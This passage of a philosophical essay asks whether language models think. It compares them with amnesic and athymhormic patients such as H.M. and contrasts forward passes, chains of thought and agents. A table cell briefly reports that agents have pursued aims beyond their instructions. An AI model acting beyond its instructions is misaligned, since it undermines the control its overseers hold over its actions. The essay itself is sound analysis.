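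In *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, Habib (2004) describes a university professor with this condition whom he followed for more than seven years. The professor had once started work at three in the morning, but now he would sit silently until the neurologist asked the first question, then answer briefly and very appropriately. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about while he waited, he always said he had had "no idea, no question, no thought at all". His memory was intact and his general intellectual level was high.

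Few people have resembled a chatbot waiting for a prompt as closely as the professor did, but he had trouble with one kind of thinking. In the card-sorting test, he hadn't found even the first rule after 50 tries. Habib also notes that prompting sometimes fails. Riveros and colleagues (2019) write in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* that the condition often comes with problems in planning and controlling behavior, though some patients have no cognitive difficulties.

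These patients also still have some drives. In an experiment reported in *Disconnecting force from money*, 13 of them squeezed a hand grip, and they squeezed harder when the researchers told them to. When they could win money by squeezing, changes in their skin showed that they responded to the size of the prize, but unlike patients with Parkinson's disease, they didn't squeeze harder for a larger one. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* reports that such people also feel hunger and pain but don't act on them.

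These cases support only the conclusion that a person can reason well at a particular moment without starting the process herself. They don't show that she could reason if she had never wanted anything.

### What the patients had before

Lasting memory and drives may be necessary for a mind to develop, even if an adult can manage some thinking without them. Similarly, builders can remove the wooden frame from under a finished stone arch, but they may still have needed it to build the arch. H.M. had spent 27 years learning about the world before his operation, and the professor had pursued his interests for decades. People whose memory or initiative had failed in infancy would be better evidence of whether a mind can develop without either.

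A language model's training is something like H.M.'s earlier life when it comes to memory, so the objection that his memory once worked doesn't show that his case is completely different from the model's. The comparison is weaker for drives, because a model may never have wanted anything during training, even while rewards were changing its weights.

Someone could also object that H.M. and the professor were whole people, whereas a language model may be more like part of one. A review of *Inference and Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes an argument by Kirk Ludwig and Wade Munroe that part of a mind can't infer. They say that one thought following another isn't enough for inference, because someone has to take the step from premise to conclusion, and that is an act. If they are right, a forward pass is a poor candidate for inference.

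But understanding a sentence doesn't seem to be an act in this sense. A passenger who overhears "the train to Leeds is canceled" can't choose not to understand it. So Ludwig and Munroe's condition could be correct for inference without ruling out the kind of thinking Somers means.

### Whether what the models do is one of the types

Even if thinking comes in types that can exist separately, what a language model does might resemble one of them without being an instance of it. Whether it is an instance depends partly on whether we sort types of thinking by what they achieve or by how they work.

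If we judge models by what they achieve, we have good reason to say that a model understands a sentence when it uses the sentence correctly to answer many new questions. We need to know much more to judge models by how they work. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that an inference has to follow a rule that applies because of how the parts of a thought fit together. Gottlieb and colleagues cite research suggesting that transformers don't handle variables in the way such rules require. Wu and colleagues found a transformer that learned to follow variables through a program, but that network performed only one formal task.

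Gottlieb and colleagues argue that association alone would count as thinking in a language model, since we already count it as thinking in people. This is a fair challenge to anyone who reserves the word "thinking" for careful reasoning. But the argument works only if the model has mental states to associate, which they assume and don't try to prove.

The claim that models do one type of thinking doesn't require that people do it too. A model could think in what Hofstadter called an alien way. But the less its processing resembles anything in a person, the less we can rely on human examples to show that it is thinking.

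### Understanding with an out-of-date world model

Newport accepts Somers's definition of thinking as using a compressed model of the world to make predictions, but he has also said that language models have no world model. Together, these lead to an unwelcome conclusion:

1. Anything that understands has a model of the world.
2. Language models have no model of the world.
3. So language models understand nothing.

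Newport can avoid the contradiction by returning to the narrower claim in his blog post, that language models have no *updatable* model of the world. A system can store a model of how things generally are without keeping it up to date.

H.M. shows that this combination is possible. In February 1968, the researchers showed him a coin with President Kennedy's head on it. He knew that Kennedy had been assassinated, but not who had succeeded him. "It must have been the vice-president, because that's the law," he said. He used a rule about American government to infer the previous office of a president he couldn't name. Another time, when Milner and colleagues were driving him home, he gave clear directions to the street where he had lived before his operation. His model of the town was years out of date, but it was still useful, and he clearly understood what a street was.

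Similarly, a language model without access to the news can explain how candidates win elections but can't say who won a recent one.

The distinction solves the problem, but if Newport agrees that the models understand in Somers's sense, he also has to allow them some picture of the present situation, which changes as new text or images arrive. Somers describes understanding as a grasp of what's going on, which a stored model alone can't provide. In his sprinkler example, ChatGPT needed the photograph as well as general knowledge about valves to work out which one to turn.

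Newport could still deny that models keep the updated picture once the context window is cleared. H.M. could similarly hold a three-figure number in mind for several minutes if nobody distracted him, and he lost it when his attention moved on. But this objection amounts to saying that models learn nothing lasting, which is already on Newport's list, so his complaint about world models then adds little to his complaint about learning.

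If understanding depends on a stored model of the world, a language model's knowledge must also be coherent enough to count as one. The evidence for this is good in small networks trained on Othello games, but mixed in those trained on Manhattan taxi rides. One taxi network's directions implied a map with impossible streets, although researchers later found a much better map in its internal activity. The evidence is weaker still for chatbots, which might rely on a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

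### Which system people have in mind

Newport was writing about a fixed network that produces one word after another. A reader replied under his post that software such as AI web browsers fits Weinstein's description much better, because it runs a model inside a feedback loop. The two of them could agree about how both systems work. The four supposed lacks look different depending on which system we mean:

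| | Forward pass | Chain of thought | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planning** | Sometimes, over a short distance, as when Claude chooses a rhyme before writing the line | Long valid plans in formal puzzles, with weaker evidence of comparing possible futures | Finishes long tasks, but these don't show how much it looks ahead |
| **World model** | Stored and updated in some small networks; less clear in chatbots | Can track a changing situation in writing, but sometimes loses track | Can also check the situation with tools and store what it finds |
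| **Drives** | Fairly consistent choices between outcomes, but no known lasting drive | Prefers some tasks, but doesn't work harder for outcomes it prefers | Has pursued aims beyond its instructions, but whether these last across unrelated tasks is unknown |
| **Lasting learning** | None, because the weights are fixed | Improves within a conversation, then loses the improvement | Keeps notes between sessions, usually with fixed weights |

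The row on drives is the least exact, because most experiments on preferences didn't compare a model's immediate answers with those it gave when it wrote out its reasoning.

An agent normally has the abilities in the other two columns. It can write a chain of thought, and each token comes from a forward pass. So if a forward pass can choose a rhyme in advance, an agent built on the same model can too. But a limit on a forward pass may not be a limit on an agent, which can go back and correct its mistakes. For the same reason, an agent's success at a two-day programming job doesn't show that the network could have done the job in a single forward pass.

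Suppose a bookseller complains that her chatbot never learns, because it makes the same mistake with her invoices in every new conversation. Her brother says his does learn, because it hasn't repeated a mistake since he corrected it in March. They can both be right, because she is using a bare model and he is using an agent that keeps notes. If they find this out and still disagree, their disagreement will be about whether the notes file is part of what learns.

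The two claims also need to be about the same system. Someone who says that a model thinks because its chain of thought contains a good proof, but can't plan because a forward pass runs only once, is describing two systems. If she means the forward pass throughout, most of Newport's list applies, but she has less thinking to cite, such as getting from "an animal that spins webs" to eight legs without writing "spider". If she means the agent, she can cite much more thinking but has to remove some items from the list.
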